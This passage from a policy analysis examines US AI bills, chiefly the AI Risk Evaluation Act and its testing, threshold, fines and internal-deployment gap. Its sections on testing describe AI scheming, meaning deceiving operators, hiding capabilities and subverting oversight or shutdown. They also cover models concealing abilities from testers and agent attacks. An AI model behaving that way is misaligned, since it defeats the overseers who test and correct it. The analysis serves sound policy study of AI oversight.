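The burden on small developers is real, and the GUARD Act does not scale its requirements to company size. It covers anyone who offers a chatbot to the public, so a student who publishes a role-playing character would have the same duties as Meta. The bill allows developers to hire an outside firm for the age checks, which would lower the cost. Supporters can fairly add that a companion chatbot made by three people can hurt a child as badly as one made by a large company. That argument is weaker for S. 1993, because Section 230 mainly helps small companies by letting them end a bad lawsuit before they run up large legal fees.

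### Which bills moved

The GUARD Act went further than anything else the pair wrote on AI, including the Evaluation Act. Its success in committee fits a wider pattern, because most of the AI bills that have advanced deal with children or with fake images of real people:

- The TAKE IT DOWN Act, which Cruz sponsored, became law in May 2025. It criminalizes publishing sexual images of people without their consent and makes platforms remove them within 48 hours.
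- The DEFIANCE Act, which lets victims of sexual deepfakes sue, passed the Senate in January 2026. The House had not taken it up by mid-November.
- The KIDS Act passed the House in June 2026, according to Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026). It would make chatbots tell minors that they are not human, a much lighter rule than the GUARD Act's ban.
- A bill requiring platforms to take down unauthorized deepfakes cleared the Judiciary Committee the same month, as told in Roll Call's *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee* (2026).
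- The Kids Online Safety Act, by Blumenthal and Blackburn, won a unanimous committee vote in August, according to Hagen (2026), in *Senate panel approves Blumenthal's Kids Online Safety Act*.

Committee assignments might explain some of this. The GUARD Act went to Judiciary, where both sponsors sit, and S. 1993 went to Commerce, where neither does. But the subject of a bill seems to have mattered at least as much, since Commerce, with Cruz in the chair, approved Blumenthal's Kids Online Safety Act.

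Senators have been more cautious about who can be sued. The DEFIANCE Act targets the individuals who make or spread a fake image, and the GUARD Act leaves cases against AI companies to government lawyers. The bills that would let ordinary people sue AI developers, over data and defective products, have not visibly advanced. A partial exception is a Hawley–Durbin bill that would let victims of child sexual abuse sue platforms that knowingly or recklessly facilitated it. Mollenkamp reported that by November 2026 the bill was part of a package of amendments to the Senate's annual defense bill. It would cover online platforms generally rather than AI developers specifically.

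Even the child-safety bills face disagreement between the House and Senate. Several senators have called the House's package "toothless", according to Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*. Seven months after its 22–0 vote, the GUARD Act was apparently still on the Senate calendar, and it too will expire on January 3.

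## The 2025 Evaluation Act: how federal testing would work

The Evaluation Act has five short sections. It would create a compulsory testing program to give Congress evidence for writing permanent rules later. The bill postpones several questions that the 2023 framework raised, including whether to license developers and whether to create a new agency.

### The threshold

The bill covers any AI system trained with more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations", which are single arithmetic steps such as an addition or a multiplication. President Joe Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which Trump later revoked, used the same threshold. SB 53, California's 2025 law on frontier developers, also uses it.

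A common rule of thumb gives a model's training compute:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the words and word fragments it learns from. The 6 arises because, for each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to correct it. Two examples fall on either side of the line:

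- A model with 405 billion parameters, trained on 15.6 trillion tokens, takes 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13), or about 3.8 × 10^25 operations. That is a little over a third of the threshold, so the bill would not cover it. These are the published figures for Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in 2024.
- A model with 1 trillion parameters, trained on 20 trillion tokens, takes 6 × 10^12 × (2 × 10^13), or 1.2 × 10^26 operations. The bill would cover it.

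The first model would also cross the threshold if its developer trained it on about 41 trillion tokens. The 2025 bill probably would not cover GPT-4, the senators' own example in 2023 of a model that should need a license. Outside estimates put GPT-4's training at roughly 2 × 10^25 operations, which is below the threshold.

A model's total parameter count can overstate the computing power used to train it, because many large models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, and the formula counts only those. If the trillion-parameter model used 50 billion at a time, its training would take 6 × 10^24 operations, far below the threshold. The formula also leaves out later training, in which developers adjust a model based on its results on practice problems. California's law expressly counts this later training toward the total. The Evaluation Act refers only to the computing power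 with which a system "was trained", wording that probably includes later training but leaves room for dispute.

The advantage of a compute threshold is that a company can estimate how much compute a model will use before training begins. But as Altman pointed out in May 2023, the threshold has to change as methods improve, because developers can then build equally capable models with fewer operations.

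The energy secretary could propose a new definition, but it would take effect only if Congress enacted a joint resolution approving it. Such a resolution must pass the same way as a bill, and the Evaluation Act does not exempt it from the filibuster. Most federal rules, by contrast, take effect unless Congress or a court stops them. The requirement fits Hawley's view that elected members, not experts, should govern. It would prevent an official from quietly extending the program to small companies, but it could also leave the 2025 threshold in place for years.

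### Who counts as a developer

A covered developer is any person or company that "designs, codes, produces, owns, or substantially modifies" an advanced system for use in interstate or foreign commerce. The bill has no exemption for universities, nonprofits or companies with little revenue, though most of them could not afford to train a system at the scale the bill covers.

The exception is a small company that starts from someone else's model. Under the bill, a company that has "substantially modified" a model has the same duties as the original developer, but the bill does not define "substantially". A firm that downloads a frontier model and retrains it on medical records might therefore have those duties.

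The bill also appears to cover foreign developers that offer their models to Americans, though collecting a fine from a company with no American offices or bank accounts would be difficult.

A company becomes a covered developer when it takes "steps to initiate a training run", before the model exists. A court would probably accept that date, although a lawyer could object that an advanced system is one that "was trained" above the threshold, so no duty arises until training passes it. Under that reading, the reference to starting a training run would have almost no effect.

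### What the government could demand

A covered developer has two duties. It must participate in the program, and it must give the energy secretary, on request, the material needed to run it. According to the text of the bill from the U.S. Congress, that material may include:

- the system's underlying code
- the data used to train it
- the model weights, which are the parameters' final values and enough, with the right software, to run the model
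- the "interface engine", or other software through which the system works
- detailed information about its training and architecture

The bill requires developers to submit information only "on request" from the secretary, although Josh Hawley's Senate office said they would have to submit product information before deploying a system. The bill also has no registration rule like the one in the 2023 framework, so the department might first learn of a training run from news reports. The secretary could solve this by sending every likely developer a standing request to report new models.

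The bill does not define "participate." Presumably a developer must let the department test its system and must cooperate with the testers. The bill also provides no way to settle disputes, for example if a company argues that testers can work through its servers and do not need a copy of the weights.

### Classified tests

The Department of Energy would have 90 days from enactment to set up the program. The bill sets no start date for developers' duties, so they would apply immediately, up to three months before there was a program to join. A court would be unlikely to fine a company for not joining a program that didn't exist yet, but the bill could avoid the problem by including a short delay before the duties begin.

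The program would offer standardized, classified tests. Red teams would simulate attacks by a skilled enemy, and their methods would have to match or exceed the "jailbreaking" techniques (tricks for getting a model to ignore its safety rules) expected in the real world. Where feasible, the department would also arrange classified assessments by independent outsiders and "blind" evaluations, presumably with testers who do not know whose model they have.

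The tests would measure how likely a system is to cause an "adverse AI incident", which the bill defines as an incident involving any of the following:

- a loss-of-control scenario
- a risk that a foreign adversary, a terrorist organization or another enemy of the United States will turn the system into a weapon
- a threat to the safety or reliability of critical infrastructure, such as the power grid
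- "a significant erosion of civil liberties, economic competition, and healthy labor markets"
- scheming behavior
- an attempt at any of these

The bill defines "scheming behavior" as behavior by an AI system to deceive its human designers or operators, such as hiding its true capabilities and objectives or trying to subvert oversight or shutdown. Deceiving an ordinary user would count only if that user were also an operator, a term the bill does not define.

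The act defines loss of control much more broadly than the phrase suggests. The definition includes a system that acts against its instructions, breaks its operators' rules, changes its safety limits without permission, goes beyond its intended scope, pursues goals its designers did not intend, or subverts oversight or shutdown. A final category covers other unpredictable behavior that is "harmful to humanity", but the first six do not require harm. A chatbot that replied in English after a user told it to write in French might qualify. Every current model would produce such incidents, so the department would have to separate the trivial ones from the dangerous ones itself.

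The definition's breadth does little harm while it only guides research, but it would matter a great deal if Congress later copied the definition into a law that made an AI system's release depend on its test results.

Some of these harms are also easier to test for than others. A red team can check whether a model helps an attacker break into a water plant's computers. No laboratory test can show that a model will erode the labor market, because that depends on how many employers buy it and how they use it. Scheming is hard to test for because a model may hide its abilities from the testers.

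After the tests, the program would give the developer a formal report identifying the risks and safety measures it had evaluated, and would recommend ways to contain or reduce the risks. The developer would not have to follow this advice. Ignoring it could look bad in a later lawsuit by an injured person if that person's lawyers could obtain the report, but they might not be able to if the report were classified.

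Secrecy also limits what the public would learn. FedScoop's *Energy Department would host AI risk program under Senate bill* quotes Blumenthal as saying the bill would give the public the information it needed to benefit from AI. Yet the bill requires reports only to developers and Congress. There are good reasons to keep a recipe for a weapon secret, but the department could at least tell the public which models it had tested, which the bill does not require.

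### Does a model have to pass?

Under the bill, nobody may deploy an advanced system unless "that person is in compliance" with the duties to participate in the testing program and to supply information. The bill sets no passing score, does not tell the department to set one, and does not mention approval. A company that met both duties could therefore release a model that had done badly on every test, even on the day it received its report.

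Several press accounts described something stricter than the bill and closer to a license. Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* reported that a model could not reach consumers until it met "required safety criteria", and referred to "government clearance". Reason wrote that developers would submit information for "testing and approval".

Reason also quoted the best-known criticism, from Dean Ball, a senior fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, who called the bill "a federally mandated veto point on the future of AI". Ball is wrong about the department's formal powers, because the secretary could not reject a model, but he has a point in practice. The bill sets no deadline for the tests and does not define when a developer has finished participating. A secretary who wanted to stop a release could keep asking for more data,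 and the company would risk a fine if it released the model anyway. The company could sue over an unreasonable delay, but the lawsuit could easily last longer than the model's time at the frontier.

Setting a deadline for the department to finish, and stating that a developer may release its system once the deadline passes, would remove most of this problem. The drawback is that an understaffed office would then let systems through untested, instead of holding up their release as it would under the Evaluation Act as written. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examined another framework with mandatory testing, in which developers could release a model if the government's evaluators ran out of time. It concluded that such a requirement is only as strong as the evaluator's capacity.

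### The fine

A person who violates the duties or the ban on deployment "shall be fined not less than $1,000,000 per day of the violation", or at least $365 million for a full year.

The minimum fine is small for a leading developer, but it would ruin a startup within weeks. Fortune reported in November, from Anthropic's securities filing, that the company's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17 billion, which is about $185 million a day. The minimum fine would take about half of one percent of that revenue, and a year of daily fines would cost the company two days of sales.

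The European Union's AI Act handles this better by tying the maximum fine for developers of general-purpose models to their size. The limit is 3 percent of worldwide annual revenue or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. At Anthropic's third-quarter revenue pace, 3 percent of annual revenue would be about $2 billion.

The Evaluation Act sets a minimum fine but no maximum, so the actual penalty could be much larger. The bill does not specify when a fine should exceed the minimum or who would impose it. Unlike the 2023 framework, it gives injured people no right to sue. A large company would probably obey anyway, since it could lose government contracts and frighten investors by openly defying a federal law. But the minimum fine would give a company racing a rival to release a model little reason to wait.

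### The plan for Congress, and nationalization

The department would have to send Congress a detailed recommendation for permanent oversight within 360 days of enactment. If it used its full 90 days to set up the program, it would have about nine months to test systems and write the recommendation. It would then update the recommendation at least once a year.

The plan would have to recommend standards, certification procedures, licensing requirements and regulatory structures based on the test results. It could propose a new agency or more funding. It would also have to outline ways to monitor AI hardware and cloud computing automatically and continuously, which would go well beyond anything in the 2023 framework. The plan would also address improvements in efficiency, which weaken the compute threshold.

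The Evaluation Act thus brings back licensing as something for the department to study. This makes political sense, because a senator who doubts that AI needs a license can still vote to collect evidence. It also addresses one of the main objections to the 2023 framework, that the government could not license models before it knew how to measure their dangers. But this approach would take longer, because Congress, which had not passed the Evaluation Act, would have to pass a second law before any model had to meet a standard.

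The bill also tells the program to help Congress determine whether AI systems could reach "artificial superintelligence". To meet the definition, a system must have three characteristics, or be easy to modify so that it has them:

- It can enable a device or software to work autonomously and effectively for long periods, in open-ended environments and toward broad objectives.
- It can match or exceed human cognitive performance across most domains or tasks.
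- It can potentially change or improve its own functions in ways that "could plausibly circumvent human control or oversight".

The bill sets a lower bar for superintelligence than the usual definition does. An AI system that only matched people at most tasks could qualify if it also had the other two characteristics, so the bill's most controversial clause would matter sooner.

That clause requires the program to develop options for preventing or managing superintelligence if it "seems likely to arise", including "potential nationalization or other strategic measures". Nationalization means that the government takes over a company or its assets. The clause would not give the department that power; it calls for a proposal, and Congress would have to decide whether to act on it. Reason still called the clause ominous, and it is unusual for a Republican senator to put the word "nationalization"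 in a bill. One defense is that the government should consider such an extreme measure before an emergency, because officials would have less time to weigh its dangers during one.

The program would end seven years after enactment unless Congress renewed it. The bill sets no separate end date for the duty to participate, but that duty would have no practical effect once the program ended.

### Systems that never leave the company

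Under the bill, to "deploy" a system means to "release, sell, or otherwise provide access" to it outside the developer's custody. This includes publishing an open-source system or giving access to a few selected customers, but not using a system only inside the company.

That is a large gap, because developers use their best models themselves before anyone else does. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, argued that the most advanced future systems will first be used inside the companies that build them, and called this a key source of both benefits and risks. A company might use such a system to design its successor. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, examined how 2025 frontier rules in the United States and the European Union handled internal use. One problem they identified was that ambiguous scope could let internal systems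 avoid the rules.

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 shows why the gap matters. OpenAI's agents were taking part in a test and OpenAI had not released the system in the ordinary sense, so the Evaluation Act's ban on deployment would probably not have applied. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argued that tests on a finished model could not have caught the problem because it arose much earlier in development. Apollo, which tests AI models for deceptive behavior, wants outside evaluators to work inside the companies with the same access as employees. It has taken steps toward becoming such an evaluator, so it has an interest in the proposal, but its account of when the problem arose does not depend on that interest.

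The Evaluation Act gives the government some power over internal systems. A company must participate and supply information starting with the training run, and it faces a daily fine if it refuses, whether or not it has released anything. The secretary could therefore demand the weights of an unreleased model and have the department test it. But the department would first have to know that the model existed, and the company could keep using it in the meantime.

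The SAFE AI Act, the House proposal by Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer, goes much further on this point. Its sponsors released a discussion draft on December 2, 2026, according to Targeted News Service. Hashim and colleagues wrote that, under the draft, government evaluators inside the companies would test models before both internal and external deployment. CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing office, could make a company limit how fast its models' capabilities grow and keep a specified level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues concluded that CAISI could in effect ban fully automated AI research.

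The SAFE AI Act would also start more slowly, with most of its measures taking effect only after 18 months, while the Evaluation Act's program would have to exist within 90 days. The House sponsors partly made up for this delay by including an emergency power, available almost immediately, to halt models. Jacobs said in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, that the power was for models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". The Evaluation Act has no emergency power.

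Covering internal use creates problems that a ban on public release does not. Developers produce many versions of a model during training and test them constantly, so a government check on each one would nearly halt research. Congress would also need to separate brief experiments from putting a model to real work, which is harder to define in a statute than public release. A simpler amendment to the Evaluation Act would require developers to notify the department when they start a large training run and again when they begin relying on the model internally. The secretary could then use the powers already in the bill.

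### Supporters, and the dispute over costs

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that considers superintelligence a threat to human survival, gave the bill one of its warmest receptions. In *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025), a member of MIRI's governance team wrote that, apart from some small issues, the bill "looks great to me". The writer praised the disclosure of information before deployment and the attention to catastrophic risks, and took the nationalization clause as a sign that the senators were serious about superintelligence.

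MIRI wanted two additions to the bill. The first was a duty to disclose systems before training and before internal use. The secretary can already request information at either stage, so the bill comes closer to this than MIRI suggested, but MIRI was right that disclosure is not automatic. The second was a requirement that the permanent plan cover other countries, since superintelligence built abroad would threaten Americans too. MIRI recommended international agreements whose members could check one another's compliance, and argued that a domestic testing program would make the United States more credible in negotiating them.

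Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) supported the bill on less alarming grounds. Its president, Brad Carson, argued that if Silicon Valley was right about what it was building, Congress needed to "get serious about federal oversight" (MacKenzie, *Sen. Hawley Introduces AI Oversight Legislation*). This argument is effective because it does not require anyone to accept a forecast from the industry's critics. A company that tells investors its AI will soon surpass human intelligence cannot easily claim that the government has nothing to examine. The argument is less persuasive to people who think the companies are exaggerating.

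Supporters also valued that the testing would be compulsory. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* contrasted this requirement with the voluntary commitments and agency guidance of earlier years. In 2026, the executive branch's own model reviews still depended on the companies' agreement, which a company can withdraw when the results become inconvenient.

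Reason's main objection to the bill was that companies would spend time and money "bubble-wrapping their tools" instead of keeping America ahead in AI. The direct expense is probably minor for a company that can afford to train a system above the threshold. Delay is more serious, since a few months can separate a leading model from an ordinary one. Foreign companies selling to Americans would face the same rule, but they could release their models elsewhere first.

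MIRI and Reason disagreed less about the bill's effects than about whether those effects were desirable. MIRI listed among the benefits a precedent for "imposing costs, even small ones, on AI development when necessary". Critics worried about the same precedent. In *Review*, Patrick Coyle, who writes about chemical plant security, noted that the bill does not authorize the department to regulate developers, but he called the combination of compulsory disclosure and fines "a de facto regulatory scheme" that would certainly become an active one (Coyle, 2025). The bill orders the department to propose licensing rules and other forms of oversight, so its sponsors evidently hoped for something similar, though any such rules would need a new act of Congress.

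### Money, stolen weights and the choice of department

The bill provides no new funding, as Coyle noted, so the department would have to pay for the program from its existing budget or wait for Congress to appropriate more. Testing frontier models takes expensive computers and people whom AI companies pay very well. Without more money, the department might accept a little paperwork as participation, or it might keep companies waiting because it had too few staff to run the tests.

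The bill also does not specify how the department should protect what it collects. Model weights may be the most valuable thing an AI company owns, and a thief who copied them could run the model without the company's safeguards. Each company now protects its own weights, but a program that gathered copies from all the leading developers would give foreign spies a single place to attack. The department could reduce this risk by testing models on the developers' premises, which the bill permits but does not require.

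Coyle raised a related concern that nothing in the bill stops the department from sharing the information or releasing it under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets the public request government records. The concern about public release seems overstated, because that law already exempts trade secrets and properly classified documents. Sharing within the government is a more realistic problem. A company might reasonably want to know whether its training data could be passed to another agency that was investigating it, and the bill does not address this.

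The senators did not say publicly why they chose the Department of Energy, but it has clear advantages. The department oversees the national laboratories that design America's nuclear weapons, and it has some of the world's fastest supercomputers, thousands of employees with security clearances, and long experience of guarding dangerous knowledge. Those strengths suit tests for biological, nuclear and cyber threats but are of little use for judging harm to civil liberties or labor markets, which the bill also assigns to the program.

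The Commerce Department, selected in all three major frontier AI proposals of late 2026, has more relevant experience with AI companies than the Department of Energy, through CAISI. But Commerce also exists to promote American business, which might make it more lenient, and it lacks the weapons laboratories. It would probably be simplest for CAISI to run the program and send classified work to the laboratories. If the Department of Energy had a second testing office, developers would have to answer similar questions twice unless Congress told the two departments to share their results.

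### The two proposals side by side

The Evaluation Act is narrower than the 2023 framework. It does not cover facial recognition or other high-risk uses, and it drops the duty to report incidents, the public database and the rules on children. But it specifies details that a statute needs and the framework lacked, including a numerical threshold, an existing department to run the program and a penalty.

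| | 2023 framework | Evaluation Act |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | "Sophisticated general-purpose" models, such as GPT-4, and models for high-risk situations, such as facial recognition | Systems trained with more than 10^26 operations, whatever their use |
| Institution | An independent oversight body | A program inside the Department of Energy, ending after seven years |
| Trigger | Developing a covered model | Starting a training run, for the duties; giving outsiders access, for the ban on deployment |
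| Standard | The company maintains programs for risk management, testing, data governance and incident reporting | The developer takes part in the program and supplies information on request |
| Penalty | None specified for operating without a license; the oversight body and injured people could sue | At least $1 million per day; no private right of action |

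## Where the proposals stopped in the Senate

Blumenthal and Hawley did not turn their 2023 framework into a bill. They introduced the Evaluation Act, but it did not get out of committee. Both times, party leaders and committee chairs were working on other plans.

### A proposal without a bill

In September 2023 Blumenthal aimed to have a detailed legislative proposal by the end of the year, but he and Hawley never produced one. During the 118th Congress they introduced a bill on Section 230, which Cruz blocked on the floor, but no bill requiring AI developers to hold a license, so no committee voted on licensing and no senator had to object to it.

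Other senators came closer to a licensing bill for AI models. In July 2023 Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, and Lindsey Graham introduced a bill to license the largest online platforms. It would have covered companies because of their dominance, whether or not they developed AI. The closest proposal came in December 2024 from a group led by Mitt Romney, a Utah Republican, about two weeks before that Congress ended.

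The one-page outline had left many questions open, which is part of the explanation. But the difficulty of drafting is probably not the whole reason, since Romney's group wrote a bill on a similar subject. Blumenthal and Hawley also had little prospect of a vote. A bill to regulate AI developers would probably have gone to the Commerce Committee, where neither of them sat, and Schumer, the majority leader, had started his own process.

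### Schumer's forums and roadmap

Schumer held nine "AI Insight Forums" between September and December 2023, with the help of Democrat Martin Heinrich and Republicans Mike Rounds and Todd Young. The guests at the first included Altman, Zuckerberg and Elon Musk. Schumer kept the press and public out of the discussion, and senators could submit questions only in writing. He argued that Congress had to learn about an unfamiliar technology before it could write good laws, and that people would speak more frankly in private.

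Hawley did not attend Schumer's first forum. He objected to inviting the heads of the largest technology companies to advise Congress behind closed doors, and compared the event to a cocktail party for the industry. His own subcommittee questioned executives in public, but no representative of workers had testified at its three hearings that year. Schumer's guests included the president of the AFL-CIO, the country's largest union federation.

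The forums led to a "roadmap" that Schumer's group published in May 2024. It called for at least $32 billion a year in federal spending on non-defense AI research and left most of the lawmaking to the committees. It did not propose a license or a new regulator. It also left committees to decide when to require pre-deployment evaluations, which the 2023 framework had already proposed requiring for sophisticated models.

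Handing the work to the committees favored senators on the Commerce Committee, who had written several AI bills, over Blumenthal and Hawley, whose subcommittee could not report a bill by itself.

### Three rivals to the framework

John Thune, then the second-ranking Senate Republican, and Amy Klobuchar introduced the Artificial Intelligence Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act in November 2023. The bill sorted AI systems by use, much as IBM had recommended to the subcommittee in May. Companies whose systems helped make decisions in areas such as housing, credit or jobs would have had to report how they managed the risks. Companies whose systems had the most sensitive uses, such as running critical infrastructure, would have had to certify that they met Commerce Department standards.

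The company itself would have certified the product. Self-certification is a much weaker control than a license, because the product can go on sale unless the government later finds a problem. It was also easier to get through committee, and the Commerce Committee approved the bill in July 2024. The full Senate never voted on it.

In April 2024, Romney, Democrat Jack Reed, Republican Jerry Moran and independent Angus King took nearly the opposite approach. Their framework covered only the extreme dangers of biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber attacks, and only models trained with at least 10^26 operations. A developer would have had to notify the government before training such a model and obtain a license before releasing it. The license would also have determined how widely the developer could share the model, so a low-risk model might be approved for open release and a more dangerous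 one only for vetted customers.

The plan from Romney's group was narrower than Blumenthal and Hawley's, since it left out facial recognition and other everyday uses, but it was stricter toward the models it covered. The government would have judged the model's safeguards, whereas the 2023 framework required only that the company maintain certain programs. The plan also addressed open-weight models, which the 2023 framework did not mention. Romney's group suggested several places to house the regulator, including the Energy Department. The Evaluation Act later named that department and used the plan's compute threshold.

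The group's December 2024 bill, which Democrat Maggie Hassan joined, would have created an AI Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department. Romney retired two weeks later, and the bill expired.

A third rival bill, the Future of AI Innovation Act, would have required the least of the companies. Maria Cantwell, the Washington Democrat who then chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, and Todd Young proposed giving the U.S. AI Safety Institute a permanent legal basis. The institute, which later became CAISI, tested models with their developers' consent. Technology companies and other groups urged the committee to approve the bill, according to the committee's *Tech leaders, AI innovators underscore importance of AI Safety Institute*.

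The committee approved the bill, but a few Republicans kept it and other AI measures out of the must-pass bills that supporters had hoped to attach them to. Axios' *Capitol Hill's AI flops in review* (2024) reported that Cruz was one of the holdouts because he considered the measures an extension of the Biden administration's approach to regulation. During the markup, he had proposed an amendment to replace the whole bill with a 10-year moratorium on Biden's AI executive order and anything similar, but no other senator supported it.

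The episode was a bad sign for the Evaluation Act. Cantwell and Young's bill had bipartisan sponsors, industry support, a favorable committee vote and the committee's chair as lead sponsor, and it proposed only voluntary testing. Blumenthal and Hawley would ask the same committee, by then chaired by Cruz, for compulsory testing with fines.

### The Evaluation Act in Cruz's committee

Hawley introduced the Evaluation Act on September 29, 2025, and the Senate referred it to the Commerce Committee the same day, according to the bill's first page. The bill mainly concerns what technology companies must do before they offer a product, and Commerce has jurisdiction over interstate commerce and technology policy. The bill could instead have gone to the Energy and Natural Resources Committee, which oversees much of the Energy Department. Neither sponsor sits on that committee, so they would not have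 had a vote there either.

Sponsors can influence which committee receives a bill by how they write it. The GUARD Act creates new crimes and gives the attorney general much of the enforcement, and it went to Judiciary, where Blumenthal and Hawley both sit. The Evaluation Act imposes a daily fine without naming anyone to collect it. Centering the bill on Justice Department enforcement might have given it a better chance of reaching Judiciary, though a testing program for commercial products would still have looked like a matter for Commerce.

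Cruz was trying to limit AI regulation when the bill arrived. Roll Call's *AI rush prompts raft of guardrail proposals* (2025) covered that year's safety bills alongside a Cruz provision that would have discouraged states from regulating AI. The Senate had voted almost unanimously that summer to remove the provision from a budget bill. In September, Cruz had also introduced a "sandbox" bill to let AI companies apply for temporary exemptions from federal rules. Because he wanted fewer federal requirements, he had no obvious reason as chair to schedule a vote on a bill that would add one.

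The Evaluation Act stopped at its referral to committee. The referral was still the latest action on the bill in June 2026, according to LegisLetter's *S. 2938*, and no markup appears to have followed by early December. The committee has neither approved nor rejected the bill.

Blackburn became a cosponsor in March 2026. Her support was valuable because she sits on the Commerce Committee, but LegisLetter counted her as the only one of the committee's 28 members to have cosponsored the bill. With all members voting, the sponsors would need 15 votes. If Blackburn and all 13 Democrats on the committee supported the bill, the sponsors would have 14 votes and need one more Republican.

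Moran might have supported the Evaluation Act. He sits on Commerce and helped write the Romney group's licensing plan, which would have required more of developers than the Act would. But he has not cosponsored the bill, and Cruz has not called a markup, so it is impossible to know how Moran would vote.

No House member appears to have introduced a companion bill, meaning one with matching text. A companion lets House committees start work early and shows that a House member is prepared to argue for the proposal, though the House can take up a Senate-passed bill without one. House members interested in frontier AI instead wrote their own bills, which placed the regulator in the Commerce Department.

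### Blackburn's larger package

In the month she signed on to the Evaluation Act, Blackburn released a discussion draft called the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act. The last part of its acronym stands for "Eliminating Regulatory Interstate Chaos Across American Industry", a reference to preemption, when federal law overrides state laws. The draft combined many earlier proposals, including the GUARD Act and the Kids Online Safety Act, and also covered copyright, deepfakes and job losses.

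The draft seems to reuse a substantial part of the Evaluation Act. *Blackburn Announces Growing Momentum for TRUMP AMERICA AI Act* (2026), from Senator Marsha Blackburn's office, includes a statement by Daniel Colson, who runs the advocacy group AI Policy Network. Colson credited Blackburn with recognizing the need to strengthen the Energy Department's ability to test the most advanced systems. He also mentioned provisions to collect data on "adverse AI incidents", including loss of control and weaponization by adversaries, which are terms the Evaluation Act uses. He did not mention the Act's ban on deployment or its million-dollar daily fine, the two provisions that make the testing compulsory.

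Unlike the Evaluation Act, Blackburn's draft would make CAISI permanent, so the Commerce Department would keep its own testing office alongside the Energy Department's program.

Blackburn presented the draft as a way to write Trump's national AI framework into law, which might win the testing program votes from Republicans who would never support a stand-alone Hawley bill. Her supporters also praised the draft for ending a "50-state patchwork" of AI rules. Hawley wanted states to remain free to regulate AI, and the Evaluation Act has no clause that overrides their laws. To pass the testing program as part of Blackburn's bill, he would probably have had to accept some preemption of state law.

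Duball (2026) reports in *Congressional stalemates take wind out of US digital policy sails* that Trump met Cruz, Blackburn and other Republican senators at the White House on July 20, 2026, about an AI package that included the Kids Online Safety Act. Cruz was considering a markup on July 29 but had not scheduled one. By Duball's count, the two chambers then had only 33 shared working days left that year. The Commerce Committee approved the Kids Online Safety Act in August, but there is no sign that the committee voted on Energy Department testing.

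### The September letter and Hawley's hearing

In mid-September 2026 Hawley and Blumenthal wrote to congressional leaders to ask for a vote on their bill, citing mainly the attacks by AI agents that summer. They wrote that Congress "cannot delay legislating to address frontier AI risks much longer", according to Solender, who obtained the letter.

The letter was an attempt to get around Cruz. Thune, by then majority leader, could have brought the bill to the floor without a committee vote if Hawley had placed a fresh copy on the calendar under Rule XIV. But Thune was already negotiating a different AI bill with Cruz and Klobuchar. A vote on the Evaluation Act would have used scarce floor time on a bill that competed with his own and was not assured of 60 votes.

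The timing was also poor, because the House was about to leave for a six-week recess that would last until after the election. Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen. John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, cited an Associated Press canvass in which members of both parties expected nothing on AI to pass. Rick Scott, a Florida Republican, listed other unfinished business, including a budget, and asked, "So you think we're going to get AI done?" Mark Warner thought Congress never acted until it had a "holy heck moment".

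Two weeks after the letter, the Homeland Security subcommittee that Hawley chairs held its hearing on the agent attacks. At the hearing, Blumenthal asked for support for the Evaluation Act. The subcommittee could publicize the bill but could not amend or report it, because the Senate had referred it to the Commerce Committee.

The hearing also suggested that few Republicans were ready to follow Hawley. Roll Call reported that Scott and Joni Ernst of Iowa stressed competition with China. Ashley Moody of Florida came somewhat closer to the sponsors, asking about transparency, information sharing and incident reporting. Andy Kim of New Jersey, the subcommittee's senior Democrat and a member of the Commerce Committee, argued that voluntary commitments from the companies were not enough.

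One witness, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, asked for more than the bill would provide. He wanted Congress to require the embedded evaluations that his organization advocates. He also wanted companies to preserve the written reasoning that agents produce as they work, so investigators could reconstruct what an agent had done.

More evidence that a direct request to the Senate would fail emerged the day after the hearing. *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection* (Belmore, 2026) reported on October 1 that a Republican objection had blocked Warner's attempt to pass an AI safety bill. Two of his other bills, on health care cybersecurity and customer service at the tax agency, passed the Senate. Hawley could have made the same kind of request for the Evaluation Act, but it would almost certainly have met an objection.

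### The Cruz–Klobuchar talks

The negotiations among Cruz, Klobuchar and Thune were much more likely than the Evaluation Act to produce a law in 2026. Cruz was the committee chair, Thune was the majority leader, and Klobuchar was a senior Democrat who could persuade others to support a bill. According to IAPP, a resignation at Anthropic was a large part of their motivation. Gold (2026) reported on September 10, in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, that they might introduce a bill as early as the following week.

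Their draft centered on a "duty of care", a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to prevent harm. A Senate aide and a lobbyist quoted in Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) said the commerce secretary could have asked a developer to prove it was taking those steps. Stan reported that the negotiators also wanted the government to be able to block unsafe models, and that the draft would override state AI laws.

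On paper this would have given the government more power than the Evaluation Act, which has no provision for rejecting a model. Under the Evaluation Act, government testers would examine the model directly, whereas under a duty of care the company would supply the proof and the secretary would decide whether its precautions were reasonable. The secretary would find it hard to challenge a developer's account without government test results, so the two approaches might have worked better together.

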